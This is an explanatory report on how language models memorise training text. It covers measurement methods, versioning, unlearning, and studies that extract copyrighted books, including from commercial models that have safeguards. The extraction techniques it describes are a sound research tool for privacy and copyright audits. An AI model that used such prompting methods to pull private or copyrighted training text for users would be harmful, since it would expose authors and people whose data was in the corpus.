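# How facts persist in language models across retraining, and why specific information is hard to remove

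## What a language model learns and how a new version is made

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Developers build one by training it on an enormous body of text, much of it from the public web, and the finished model can answer questions, write code or hold a conversation. It also retains some of the content of its training text. A model may be able to recite a well-known speech, name the capital of Peru, repeat an error that many websites share, or complete a private person's contact details. Developers want some of this content in the model, but they would rather remove content that breaches privacy or copyright, is false, or includes questions they later use to test the model.

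Companies often replace their models, and a newer version may inherit content from an older one. Researchers therefore ask which content stays in a model, how it reaches the next version, and what it takes to remove it. The answers depend on how training works and on what a company means by a "new version", which can mean at least four different procedures.

### Tokens, weights and prediction

Before a model processes text, software splits the text into tokens, which are words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, while a rare surname may take three or four. The model's knowledge is stored in numbers called weights. A small model has about a billion of them, and a large one has hundreds of billions or more. The program combines a sequence of tokens with the weights to compute a probability for every token that could come next.

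*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to explain how developers score a model. Given "I really like", the model assigns some probability to "chocolate" as the next token, and the score is the negative natural logarithm of that probability. A probability of 0.5 gives a score of 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6. The loss is the average of these scores over all the tokens in a text. Training changes the weights slightly to reduce the loss, then moves on to more text. The calculation is the same whether the next token belongs to a proverb, a phone number or a wrong date, so it doesn't distinguish content worth keeping from content that somebody will later want removed.

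Pretraining, the first and largest stage, trains a predictor on a very large corpus. Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that most other techniques in modern AI harness what this simple process produces. The corpora contain trillions of tokens, with 36 trillion for the Qwen3 models, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (2025). Much of the text comes from crawl snapshots, which are dated collections of web pages such as a single release of Common Crawl, a public web archive. The date of the newest material determines the model's knowledge cutoff, the date after which its training data contains little or nothing.

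Pretraining produces a base model, which continues whatever document it is given. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, lists three methods: fine-tuning on example answers, training on human preferences between answers, and reinforcement learning on tasks whose results a program can check. Raschka's summary, that pretraining gives the model knowledge and post-training lets the model access it, is a rule of thumb, because fine-tuning can also teach new facts. However, research reviewed in *The Future of Facts* (2026) found that teaching facts this way is slow and can lead models to make things up.

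### Passages, facts and skills

The content that a model takes from its training text comes in different forms, and removing one form can leave another untouched.

The most literal thing a language model can learn is a passage, word for word. Memorisation here means that a model gives a specific training passage a much higher probability than comparable text it never saw. Extraction means getting the model to reproduce such a passage in its output. Researchers have several competing formal measures, but a common test, which *FictionalQA* (2025) also uses, is to cut a training passage in two, give the model the first half, and check whether it writes the second half exactly.

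A model that has learned a fact can state it in many wordings, including some that appear nowhere in its training data. *FictionalQA* tests for this by asking questions about facts that appeared in the training data only inside longer documents, and notes that models very often learn a fact without memorising any document that contains it. This is a problem for anyone trying to remove content. A publisher may be satisfied once a model can no longer recite an article, but a person whose medical history appeared in that article would not be if the model could still answer questions about the illness.

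Whether a model gives a fact can also depend on how the question is asked. Earlier experiments, recounted in *The Future of Facts*, found that fine-tuning a model on "A is B" does not teach it "B is A". *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) examines how access to a fact can depend on which name for a person or place the question uses. In *Memory vs. Context?*, Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026) asked 31 models about world capitals while the prompt contained a statement that contradicted what the models had learned. Changing only the phrasing of the question could change how often a model relied on its memorised answer by up to 80 percentage points. A model that fails to give a fact when asked in one way may well give it when asked in another, so a single failed question is poor evidence that the fact is absent.

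A language model also learns general skills, such as French grammar, long division or writing a sorting routine. It learns each skill from many documents, none of which is essential. Skill is hard to distinguish from recall because both produce right answers. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) separates memorisation, which typically survives only small changes to a question's wording, from comprehension and reasoning. It notes that MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, includes many items that a model can answer by recalling a stored definition.

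### Four ways to make a new version

Version numbers reveal little about how a company made a model. The table shows what each of the four main procedures for making a new version carries over from an earlier model.

| Procedure | Old weights | Old data | Old outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining from scratch: a new model from random weights | No | Usually in part, since developers reuse and refresh their corpora | Only if the corpus includes text that earlier models wrote |
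| Continued pretraining: more next-token training on new text | Yes | Its effects are in the weights; the text itself returns only if developers mix it in again | Only if the new text includes model-written text |
| New post-training on an old base model | Yes | Its effects are in the weights; the pretraining text itself seldom returns | Often, as example answers that earlier models wrote |
| Distillation: a student model learns from a teacher's outputs or probabilities | Only if the student starts as a cut-down copy of an older model | Only if the student trains on the same documents | Yes, by definition |

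Some new models are trained from scratch. Google, for example, describes Gemini 3 Pro in its *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) as "not a modification or a fine-tune of a prior model". But a model trained from scratch can still learn from much of the same data as its predecessor. A.X K2, the successor to the Korean company SKT's A.X K1, went through a new pretraining run of about 8.2 trillion tokens. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026), the components of its corpus were largely those of A.X K1, with newer snapshots of the web and code collections and a larger share of software-engineering material. A web page that was online for both snapshots can therefore reach both models, even if the new model reuses none of the old one's weights.

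In continued pretraining, a new model starts from an existing model's weights. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes how the coding model Composer 2 began as Kimi K2.5, a general model from another company. Composer 2's developers trained it further on a mix dominated by code, then applied fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Composer 2 therefore started with everything Kimi K2.5 had retained from its own training data, wanted or not. Developers who fear that new text will displace old knowledge can mix some of the old training data into the new, which is called replay.

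New post-training on an old base model changes the assistant but leaves the foundation largely in place. DeepSeek's R1-Zero is a pure case, which Lambert describes as reinforcement learning applied directly to the base model, with no fine-tuning on examples beforehand. The research firm SemiAnalysis holds that OpenAI's o1, o3 and GPT-5 series all rest on base models from the era of GPT-4o, which came out in May 2024. OpenAI has never confirmed this, according to a Chinese-language article, 机器之心's *刚刚，OpenAI最大预训练模型Doug曝光* (2026). Reuse is at least economically plausible. In SemiAnalysis estimates that Lambert reproduces, pretraining fell from 67% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined computing in early 2024 to 7% in late 2026, while post-training and reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 55%.

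In distillation, a student model trains on a teacher model's output, either finished text or the probabilities behind it. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes a family of small models that also inherit weights from a larger one. The developers cut parts out of an existing model, Mistral Small 3.1, then trained the smaller model to match the original's raw scores for each next token, and repeated the cutting and training for each smaller size. *Mi:dm 2.0 Korea-centric Bilingual Language Models* (2026) describes a similar process for the Mini version of Mi:dm 2.0, a Korean–English model. The developers worked in two steps because distillation across a large gap in size often fails. Their stated purpose was to retain the larger model's knowledge. The smaller model may retain unwanted knowledge too, and experiments are needed to find out how much.

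Developers also combine these procedures. Several now post-train a set of specialist models and distil them into a single final model; Lambert gives DeepSeek V4 and Nemotron 3 Ultra as examples. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 models generated synthetic training data for the Gemini 3 Pro family, which makes ordinary training similar to distillation.

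Google's Flash models appear to retain knowledge from an older model across several versions. Gemini 3 Pro has a knowledge cutoff of January 2025, and Google lists Gemini 3.5 Flash as based on it. According to Google DeepMind's model cards, *Gemini 3.6 Flash* (2026), *Gemini 3.7 Flash* (2026) and *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) each build on the previous version. Gemini 3.8 Flash, released in September 2026, has a stated cutoff of March 2026, but Google DeepMind warns that its knowledge may be limited to January 2025 in some domains. The model card doesn't specify what kind of further training the model received, and "based on" could refer to any procedure in the table except retraining from scratch. Still, the two dates are what one would expect if newer training data covered some subjects and the model's knowledge of the rest came from Gemini 3 Pro.

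### Two senses of contamination

People who work on training data use the word "contamination" for two different problems.

Benchmark contamination is the presence of a test's own questions or answers in the training data. The material may be accurate and harmless, but it makes the test less reliable, since a high score may reflect recall of the answers. Developers usually look for contamination by matching strings of text. *Think Twice* (2026) describes a check for the Metis-1.6 models that compared all 806 files of an 805-billion-token corpus with the evaluation benchmarks, using 13-grams, which are runs of thirteen consecutive units of text. This method can miss reworded or translated questions because they share few such runs with the originals.

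"Contamination" can also mean errors or unwanted material in the data, such as false claims, private details, pirated books or illegal images. Here the content itself is the problem, and developers use other filters. Google lists filters for safety and quality, along with the removal of duplicates. According to the *A.X K2 Technical Report*, SKT's developers replaced the email addresses and phone numbers they detected with neutral placeholders and kept the surrounding text for training. Rules of this kind work best on content with a recognisable pattern, such as phone numbers. A false date in a well-written article has no such pattern, and neither does an account of someone's divorce. This report uses "benchmark contamination" only for test material and "unwanted content" for the rest.

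### Why there is no record to delete

An administrator can find and delete one customer's row in a database without changing any other row. A language model's weights have no such rows, and they have far too little capacity to hold a copy of the training text. *Large language models and the entropy of English* lists one small model with 1.23 billion weights that was trained on up to 9 trillion tokens, more than 7,000 for every weight.

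The way training proceeds makes matters worse. In its simplest form, each step follows the rule

*new weights* = *old weights* − *η* × *g*(*old weights*, *text*)

where *g* is the gradient, the direction in which the loss on the current batch of text rises fastest, and *η* is a small number that sets the size of the step. One batch can shift nearly all the weights a little, and the next batch shifts the same weights again. Suppose an engineer had saved the exact change that one private letter caused. Subtracting it at the end would still not give the model that would have existed without the letter, because *g* depends on the weights as they stood at each step, and the letter had already altered them for every step that came after. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, accordingly describe models as snapshots of a process that unfolds over time.

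Experiments point the same way. In a 2024 study discussed by Biderman and colleagues, Huang and others transferred internal signals between models to find out which parts produce a memorised passage. They could not attribute the passage to specific weights alone. In over half of the interventions that produced memorised tokens, the parts involved were ones the model uses for language in general. Biderman and colleagues suggest that this explains why attempts at removal so often degrade the whole model. Other studies, cited in *The Future of Facts*, suggest instead that factual associations concentrate in particular layers of a model. But each layer holds a vast number of associations, so knowing the layer is not enough to delete a single fact.

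That leaves developers with three indirect methods. They can delete the documents and retrain from scratch, which is expensive and works only if they find every copy. They can attempt unlearning, which changes a trained model to remove chosen content without a full retraining. Unlearning needs a forget set, whose influence the developers want to remove, and a retain set, on which the model must perform as well as before. They can also use suppression, which stops the model from showing content that its weights still hold. A model that has lost the content and one that still holds it may give the same refusal to a single question.

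## How memorisation is defined and measured

Researchers cannot look up a passage in a model's weights, so they infer memorisation from the text the model generates or from the probabilities behind that text. Both kinds of evidence can mislead. A model may correctly complete a sentence it never memorised because the ending is easy to guess, or it may have memorised a passage that a particular prompt doesn't elicit. Estimates therefore depend heavily on the measure. For one model, the share of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorised is 12% under one defensible measure and 68% under another.

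### One prefix, one answer

The standard measure of memorisation is discoverable extraction. This test splits a training passage into a prefix and a suffix, usually 50 tokens each, and gives the model the prefix. The model continues it by greedy decoding, always picking the most probable next token. The passage counts as memorised if the model reproduces the suffix exactly.

*Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (Carlini, Lee and colleagues, 2022) showed that models prompted with the start of a training passage reproduce more training text when they are larger, when the text appears more often in the training data, and when the prompt is longer. Longer prompts reveal more of what the same weights already hold, so an extraction rate means little without the prompt length used to measure it.

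In *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2025) called the yes-or-no result of the greedy-decoding test unreliable. Chat services usually sample, drawing each token at random according to its probability, so one prompt can produce many different outputs. Greedy decoding produces only one of them, and a single wrong token makes the test fail.

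Near misses like this are common. Chen and Shokri (2026), in *LLMs Leak Training Data Beyond Verbatim Memorization*, count how many tokens of a suffix were not the model's first choice. A count of zero is an exact match. About 90% of the training sequences they examined had a higher count, so the standard test would not have counted them as memorised. These sequences were not necessarily all memorised, because a model also guesses many tokens correctly in text it has never seen, and the count alone does not separate guesses from memory.

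### Counting the samples

Probabilistic extraction replaces the yes-or-no answer with a number. The probability that a model writes a given suffix is the product of the probabilities it gives each token in turn:

*p* = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*₅₀

If the model gives each of the 50 correct tokens a probability of 0.9, then *p* = 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, and the suffix appears on average once in 194 attempts. The chance of at least one match in *n* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ, so reaching a 95% chance takes about 580 attempts. The suffix would simply pass the greedy test, because a token with a probability of 0.9 is always the first choice.

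A test based on greedy decoding can also miss memorised text. If a model is almost certain of 49 of a passage's 50 tokens but gives the remaining one a probability of 0.45 and a rival token 0.5, greedy decoding will never produce the passage, even though sampling will produce it nearly half the time.

Researchers can run the whole passage through the model once and read off the probability of each token, without drawing the samples. This is easiest with open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download.

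Researchers still have to choose how probable a model's reproduction of a passage must be for the passage to count as memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, set the threshold at 0.1%, or one match in 1,000 attempts. Some passages far exceed it. Llama 1 30B, an early open-weight model from Meta, would reproduce one quotation from *The Great Gatsby* in fewer than three attempts on average. To check the threshold, the team tested newer Llama models on books published after those models had finished training. Apart from copyright notices and popular quotations, nothing in the books came near 0.1%. The threshold was therefore high enough to avoid false positives, but it was probably far too high, and the check didn't show how to choose a better one.

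### Comparing with text the model has not seen

Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, supply such a rule. They begin with a deliberately flawed test to show why a raw score can't establish memorisation by itself. They gave an assistant model, OLMo 2 32B Instruct, 3,000 passages from its training data and asked it to repeat each one word for word. It succeeded with 70.1% of them, and with 70.6% of another 3,000 passages from after its training cutoff. The second figure shows that the model was copying from the prompt.

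The most direct way to test whether a model has memorised a passage would be to train it twice, once with the passage and once without, and compare the results. *The Landscape of Memorization in LLMs* (Xiong, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) calls this counterfactual memorisation. Retraining for every passage would take too much compute, so researchers who use this approach leave out whole blocks of data at a time.

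A matched comparison is cheaper because it keeps the model and changes the text. The researcher collects controls, which are passages that resemble the candidate in source, format and length but that the model cannot have seen, usually because they are too recent. Candidate and controls get the same kind of prompt and the same scoring. The researcher then calculates

*p-value* = (1 + number of controls scoring at least as high) / (*N* + 1)

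where *N* is the number of controls. This is a conformal test, a statistical method that relies only on ranking.

If two of 99 controls score at least as high as the candidate passage, the p-value is (1 + 2)/100, or 0.03. If the model had never seen the passage, the passage's score would be equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, and would land in the top three only 3% of the time. A researcher who accepts a false-positive rate of 5% would therefore call the passage memorised. If six controls had scored as high, the p-value would be 0.07 and the researcher would make no claim. With 99 controls the p-value can't fall below 0.01, so a researcher who wants a false-positive rate of 0.1% needs at least 999 controls.

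The false-positive rate applies to each passage separately, so testing 1,000 unseen passages at 5% should produce about 50 false positives. The result also depends on the controls. If they are harder to predict than the candidate, the threshold is too low and the test can wrongly flag the candidate as memorised. If some of them contain text from the training data, such as an old quotation in a new article, the threshold is too high and the test misses real memorisation.

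The 2026 team tested OLMo 2 32B, a base model whose training data is public, on Wikipedia passages. They took 5,000 passages from entries dated between January 2021 and the training cutoff in December 2023, and 5,000 controls from entries dated 2024. Given a 50-token prefix, the model completed the next 10 tokens correctly for 7.54% of the training passages. The false-positive floor, the rate at which the same test flags unseen text, was 1.84%, so predictability accounted for about a quarter of the apparent extraction. With 50-token suffixes, the model completed only 0.74% of the training passages, but the floor dropped to 0.04%. That 0.04% came from a single control, which turned out to contain text from the training data.

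Longer suffixes were also better at detecting memorisation when the team used probabilities instead of exact matches. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because the model gave nearly that high a probability to some suffixes that weren't in its training data. A 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the team counted 2.64% of the 50-token suffixes as memorised and 1.06% of the 10-token ones, even though the longer test gave lower raw rates.

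### Memorised but out of reach

A single book requires a slightly different method because there is no population of passages to sample from. Cooper and colleagues took four books from the training data of Llama 3.1 70B and matched each with a newer book by the same author, published after the model's training cutoff. They first removed old quotations from the newer books. For example, *Sunrise on the Reaping*, the control for *The Hunger Games*, repeatedly quotes Edgar Allan Poe's "The Raven", which was almost certainly in the training data. They then scored overlapping passages throughout both books and used the highest score in the newer book as the threshold for the older one.

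The thresholds were between 10⁻²⁷ and 10⁻²¹. They are this small because a suffix's probability is the product of the probabilities of its 50 tokens. A suffix reaches 10⁻²¹ if the geometric mean of its token probabilities is about 38%, and no 50-token stretch of the authors' new prose scored higher than that.

By this standard, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and just over half (53.3%) of *The Hunger Games*. The share was 31.3% for Ta-Nehisi Coates's essay collection *We Were Eight Years in Power* and practically zero for the thriller *Killer Instinct*, in which only one passage met the threshold. Each threshold is based on one comparison book and has no guaranteed false-positive rate. However, the results do not depend on marginal cases, since 55.6% of *The Da Vinci Code* still passed when the threshold was 100,000 times higher.

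Most of this text would never appear in practice. A suffix with a probability of 10⁻²¹ needs about 3 × 10²¹ attempts for a 95% chance of one match, which would take nearly seven times the age of the universe at 1,000 attempts a second. The team therefore reserves the term "extractable memorisation" for passages that clear the matched threshold and can be obtained in a realistic number of attempts. With a limit of 100,000 attempts, 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* qualified word for word, or 18.7% if a few tokens could differ.

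A developer asked to remove content could bring the 12.3% figure close to zero while most of the content counted in the 68.5% figure remained in the weights.

### Disputed evidence

Much of the published disagreement about memorisation comes from studies without a matched comparison. Cooper and colleagues argue that four of these studies overstate extraction, for example by counting very short matches or using prompts that give away part of the answer. In the Wikipedia trial, roughly a quarter of the apparent successes with ten-token matches would be expected even for text the model had not seen.

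Other researchers, by contrast, have concluded that reproducing a text is weak evidence of having trained on it. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on 33.6 billion tokens of web text. They collected the 50-token sequences that each model could complete when given the first half. The model with 1.6 billion weights could complete 151,598 of them. They then deleted every exact copy of those sequences from the training data and trained new models from scratch. The new models still completed up to 40% of the deleted sequences. When they instead deleted any stretch of text that shared even five consecutive tokens with one of the sequences, the figure fell to about 1%.

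For each remaining sequence the team looked up, they found near-duplicates in the original data that differed just enough for the filter to miss them. Under the strictest filter, the remaining sequences were mostly patterns that a model can continue without having seen them, such as counting in Roman numerals. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) ran the same test on a smaller OLMo 2 model. Many of the passages the model could complete were software licences and other boilerplate, which tend to circulate in many slightly different copies.

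Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, object on different grounds. The right prompt can make a model output almost any string, and a model can add two numbers correctly without having seen that sum before. Cooper and colleagues later supported the point about prompts with an automated search, which found a prompt that made Llama 2 13B very likely to produce a remark by the basketball player Jalen Brunson from the 2026 NBA Finals, long after the model was trained.

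Morris and colleagues instead define memorisation by compression. A model has memorised a passage to the extent that the passage takes fewer bits to encode with that model than with a reference model that represents general knowledge of language. Suppose the reference model gives each token in a 50-token passage a probability of 0.3, and the tested model gives each 0.9. The passage takes about 87 bits to encode with the reference model and 8 with the tested model, so the tested model holds about 79 bits of information specific to that passage.

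Morris and colleagues also used this method to measure how much a model can store. Using random strings, which contain no general patterns to learn, they found a capacity of about 3.6 bits per weight. At that rate, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 3.6 gigabytes, far less than the roughly 7 terabytes of text used to train one model of that size. This extrapolation is rough because they worked with much smaller models.

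Cooper and colleagues reply that near-duplicates are effectively training data, so a model that completes a deleted sequence because it was trained on a close copy has still memorised that sequence. The near-duplicates that Liu and colleagues found support this reading. The two teams seem to disagree more about what counts as training on a text than about what models do.

A matched comparison answers the objection about predictability. Copying, arithmetic and counting raise the scores of well-chosen controls as much as those of the candidates, so the threshold rises too and these abilities alone do not produce a positive result. However, the comparison does not show where a memorised passage came from. The source could be the original document, a pirated copy or a review that quotes it, and deleting one of these would leave the others in the data.

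Failing the test is only weak evidence that a model has not memorised a passage, because the method limits how often researchers wrongly claim memorisation but not how often they miss it. The model may hold the passage in a form that this prompt or scoring method does not bring out. The test also concerns only wording. As the *FictionalQA* experiments showed, a model can learn the facts in a document without memorising the document itself.

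### Changing the prompt or the checkpoint

Small changes to a test can alter which passages it finds. *Towards More Realistic Extraction Attacks* (More, Ganesh and Farnadi, 2025) studied Pythia and OLMo, two model families whose training data and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training) are public. For Pythia, the study sampled 100,000 sequences from the first 100,000 training steps and tested only checkpoints from that point onwards, so every checkpoint had already been trained on all the sampled sequences.

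Longer prompts extracted more text overall, but some passages appeared only with shorter prompts, in smaller models or at earlier checkpoints. Minor changes to the prompt raised the total by more than 20%, and pooling several checkpoints raised it to as much as 1.5 times the total from one checkpoint. Combining prompts and checkpoints extracted about twice as much text as a single test. The gains persisted when developers had removed duplicates from the training data.

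These totals count a passage as extracted if it appears in any attempt, so more attempts also mean more lucky guesses. The team's standard test required 50 matching tokens, so lucky guesses should be rare. With shorter targets, researchers would have to give the controls the same number of attempts.

A model may produce a passage at one checkpoint but not at another, so failing to extract it from the latest release does not show that it is no longer memorised. Companies also release many versions trained on overlapping data, and a person with access to several can extract more than they could from any one of them.

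### How much of a book comes out

Average extraction rates hide large differences between works. Cooper and colleagues (2025) tested 14 open-weight models on 200 titles from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers used for training. Llama 3.1 70B had memorised about 0.6% of randomly chosen passages from the collection, but effectively all of George Orwell's *1984*. Most of the 200 books showed little or no memorisation in any model.

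The next table shows the share of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* that lies within suffixes a model would reproduce with at least the stated probability. All three models were trained on Books3.

| Model | 1% or more | 10% or more | 50% or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 75.4% | 43.3% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 15.0% | 4.4% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.4% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

No model exceeded 0.4% at any of these levels for *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the authors who sued Meta. Results for other books depended heavily on the prompt. At the 0.1% standard, Llama 3.1 70B would reproduce about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* when given 50-token prefixes and nearly 80% when given 800-token ones.

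These figures describe passages of a book, and the tester has to supply the text before each one. To see whether a model could reproduce a book without that help, the team gave Llama 3.1 70B only the opening words of the *Harry Potter* novel. It generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, with a similarity score of 0.992 out of 1. They describe this as an extreme case, unlike most of the books they tested. Whether such weights are legally a copy of the book is a separate question.

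Commercial models are harder to study because their developers add safeguards against unwanted output and seldom disclose the training data. Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting books from production language models*, tested four commercial models in August and September 2025. They recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* novel from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. They counted only nearly exact stretches of at least 100 words in the right order, so it is implausible that the matches arose by chance. Across the eleven copyrighted books they tried, most runs recovered 10% or less.

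Each percentage comes from the best single run for that model, and the settings differed between models, so the percentages cannot be used to rank the models by how much they have memorised. GPT-4.1 refused to continue past the end of the first chapter, so its 4.0% does not establish how much of the book its weights contain.

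## What decides whether content is kept during training

Llama 3.1 70B can reproduce nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* novel but almost none of *Sandman Slim*, although Meta trained it on both. This could be because *Harry Potter* is copied, quoted and discussed more online, or because its sentences are easier to predict. Researchers separate such causes by adding their own text to the training data and changing one thing at a time.

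### The number of copies

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, trained eight core models for this purpose. The models have 1 billion or 8 billion weights and were trained on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. Each combination has two versions, one trained on the web text alone and one on the same text with additions such as book passages, invented biographies, chat logs and test questions. The team randomly assigned each item to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, so items with 64 copies were on average no more famous or predictable than items with 4. They also deleted 7,540 web documents that matched the additions, to keep the counts accurate. The additions made up only 0.08% of the smaller corpus and did not affect the models' general abilities.

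The table gives results for the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens. Each figure is the chance that the model assigns a lower loss to an inserted item than to a similar item it never saw, so 50% means the model shows no sign of having seen the text.

| Copies in training | Passages from little-read books | Biographies |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 54% |
| 4 | 56% | 65% |
| 16 | 73% | 90% |
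| 64 | 99.6% | 100% |
| 256 | 100% | 100% |

A single copy had almost no detectable effect, while 64 copies made the text nearly certain to stand out. The number of copies needed to detect an effect also depends on the test. In the 8-billion-weight model trained on the smaller corpus, the loss on Wikipedia passages was measurably lower after 4 copies, but exact reproduction became detectable only at 16. At 16 copies, the same model could fill in a missing detail of a biography almost every time when given the rest of the text, but it did much worse when given only the person's name.

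Other research suggests that memorising a passage word for word takes repetition. Biderman and colleagues note that when a model seems to have memorised something after one exposure, it has often reconstructed a template or a common pattern.

### Near-copies

Counting exact copies understates how often a model is trained on a passage. People quote, trim and lightly edit text from other web pages, and successive crawls may capture slightly different versions of the same page.

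Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2026), in *The mosaic memory of large language models*, measured how much such near-copies count. They continued the pretraining of four small models on data containing planted 100-token passages and altered versions of each, then measured how reliably they could tell the planted passages from similar ones they had left out. They repeated the training with exact copies only, to find how many made the planted passages equally easy to identify. A near-copy with 10 of its 100 tokens replaced had 0.60 to 0.65 times the effect of an exact copy, and one with half its tokens replaced still had 0.13 to 0.19 times the effect.

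The models memorised shared tokens more than shared meaning. Near-copies of a passage strengthened memory of it only marginally more when the replacement words preserved its sense than when they were random. Inserting random tokens into the copies reduced memorisation surprisingly little. In one model, a near-copy with 10 random tokens after every 20 original ones contributed 0.70 times as much to memorisation as an exact copy.

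Near-copies are also very common. Shilov and colleagues studied SlimPajama, a large pretraining corpus from which its developers had already removed duplicate documents. They found that a passage with 1,000 exact copies had on average another 3,000 versions that differed by no more than about 10 tokens in 100. If each version counts as 0.6 of an exact copy, together they count as 1,800, so a developer who deleted only the exact copies would leave the larger source of memorisation in place. This estimate is rough because the experiments used far fewer copies, but it fits the earlier finding by Liu and colleagues that models could complete many sequences even after the team had deleted every exact copy.

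### Model size and the surrounding corpus

The larger Hubble model memorised more than the smaller one at every number of copies, and its memorisation became measurable after fewer copies. Wei and colleagues inserted the same items the same number of times into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly all their tests, memorisation rose more slowly with the number of copies when the corpus was larger. They call this dilution and recommend it to reduce the risk from sensitive data.

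Developers often enlarge the model and the corpus together, so the two effects work in opposite directions. Hubble's results therefore don't show how many copies would be safe in a commercial model. Meta trained Llama 3, for example, on 15 trillion tokens, 30 times as many as in the largest Hubble corpus, and the largest Llama 3 models have far more weights than any Hubble model.

Dilution affects facts as well as passages, and it affects rare facts far more than common ones. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on invented facts mixed with junk text, with seven junk tokens for every useful one. When each useful fact appeared 100 times, the junk cut the amount of useful knowledge the model stored by a factor of 20. That factor fell to 3 at 300 appearances and 1.3 at 1,000.

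When Allen-Zhu and Li put a special token in front of every useful text, the 20-fold loss shrank to twofold. A website's name at the top of each page could have the same effect, so a model may retain text from a fact-rich site better than the same text from elsewhere.

### Early and late in training

Wei and colleagues also trained six models with 1 billion weights, inserting all the copies of the added text during one half or one quarter of training. A model that received the copies only in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while one that received them only in the last quarter memorised more than a model that received them throughout. Checkpoints from these runs show that memory of the inserted text builds up while the copies are arriving and fades after they stop.

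Zuo, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Train Smarter, Not Longer*, measure this fading with the loss retention gap:

*gap*(*τ*) = *loss when the model first meets a passage* − *loss on it after τ more tokens of training*

If the loss on a passage is 3.0 when the model first sees it and 2.8 after a billion more tokens of other text, the gap is 0.2. This gap shrinks towards zero as the model forgets the passage. The retention window is the longest stretch of further training over which the gap stays above a chosen threshold. Zuo and colleagues define the full memorisation window as the shorter of the retention window and the amount of training after which more repetition starts to harm performance on new problems.

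Recording the first loss on every passage would take too many resources, so the team instead compared a saved checkpoint's loss on text from *τ* tokens earlier with its average loss on text it had not yet been trained on. This comparison also avoids mistaking general improvement for memory of a passage, since a model that gets better at predicting all text will have a lower loss on an old passage even if it remembers nothing specific about it.

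In a model with 100 million weights, the gap was largest for text that had appeared in training about 150 million tokens earlier, and most of the gap disappeared between 1 billion and 5 billion tokens after the text appeared. The curves for checkpoints from 20 billion to 500 billion tokens overlapped, so the model forgot about as quickly late in training as early on.

This may help to explain dilution. Sixteen evenly spaced copies arrive about every 6 billion tokens in Hubble's smaller corpus and every 31 billion in the larger one, so a model trained on the larger one has more time to forget each copy before the next. But the Hubble models are much larger than the one Zuo and colleagues tested, and their windows may be longer. Wider spacing also doesn't always weaken memory. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) describes fine-tuning experiments in which models learned to rewrite emails that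 contained a planted code. Codes that appeared 125 updates apart left a stronger trace than codes that appeared 16 updates apart, though with the wider gap the first appearance also came at a higher learning rate.

The learning rate is the size of each training step, and it accounts for much of the effect of position. Most developers train with AdamW, an update rule that also shrinks the weights slightly at every step, which is called weight decay. The share of the final weights that comes from step *i* is

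*c*ᵢ = *η*ᵢ*λ* × (1 − *η*ᵢ₊₁*λ*) × … × (1 − *η*ₜ*λ*)

where *η* is the learning rate at each step, *λ* is the strength of the weight decay and *t* is the last step. If *ηλ* stays at 0.00003 for 100,000 steps, the change from the first step shrinks to about 5% of its original size by the end. Changes from the last steps barely shrink, but developers usually lower the learning rate towards the end, so those changes are small to begin with. The strongest memory should therefore be of text from late in training, though not always from the very end.

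Bergsma, Dey and Hestness (2025), in *Predicting Training Re-evaluation Curves Enables Effective Data Curriculums for LLMs*, tested this by computing each finished model's loss on its training batches, in the order it was trained on them. Their 600 curves, from models of 111 million to 3.9 billion weights, have a valley rather than the flat line that equal retention would produce. The valley's position depends mainly on the learning rate and the weight decay. In one schedule, the learning rate dropped to 1% of its peak after 70% of training, and the valley came before the drop. The valley also became shallower as the corpus grew relative to the model, which fits the dilution result.

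To check that the valley marks the best-retained data, the team trained ten models for each of three learning-rate schedules. For each schedule, the ten models received the same 5 billion tokens of code-heavy text, each in a different tenth of training. The models that received this text in the valley predicted code best.

### The dispute over order

These findings reverse an earlier one. In 2023, the developers of the Pythia models predicted that a model would be more likely to memorise data from later in training, but their first experiments suggested that order made no difference. Biderman, who led that work, and colleagues now report that later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction.

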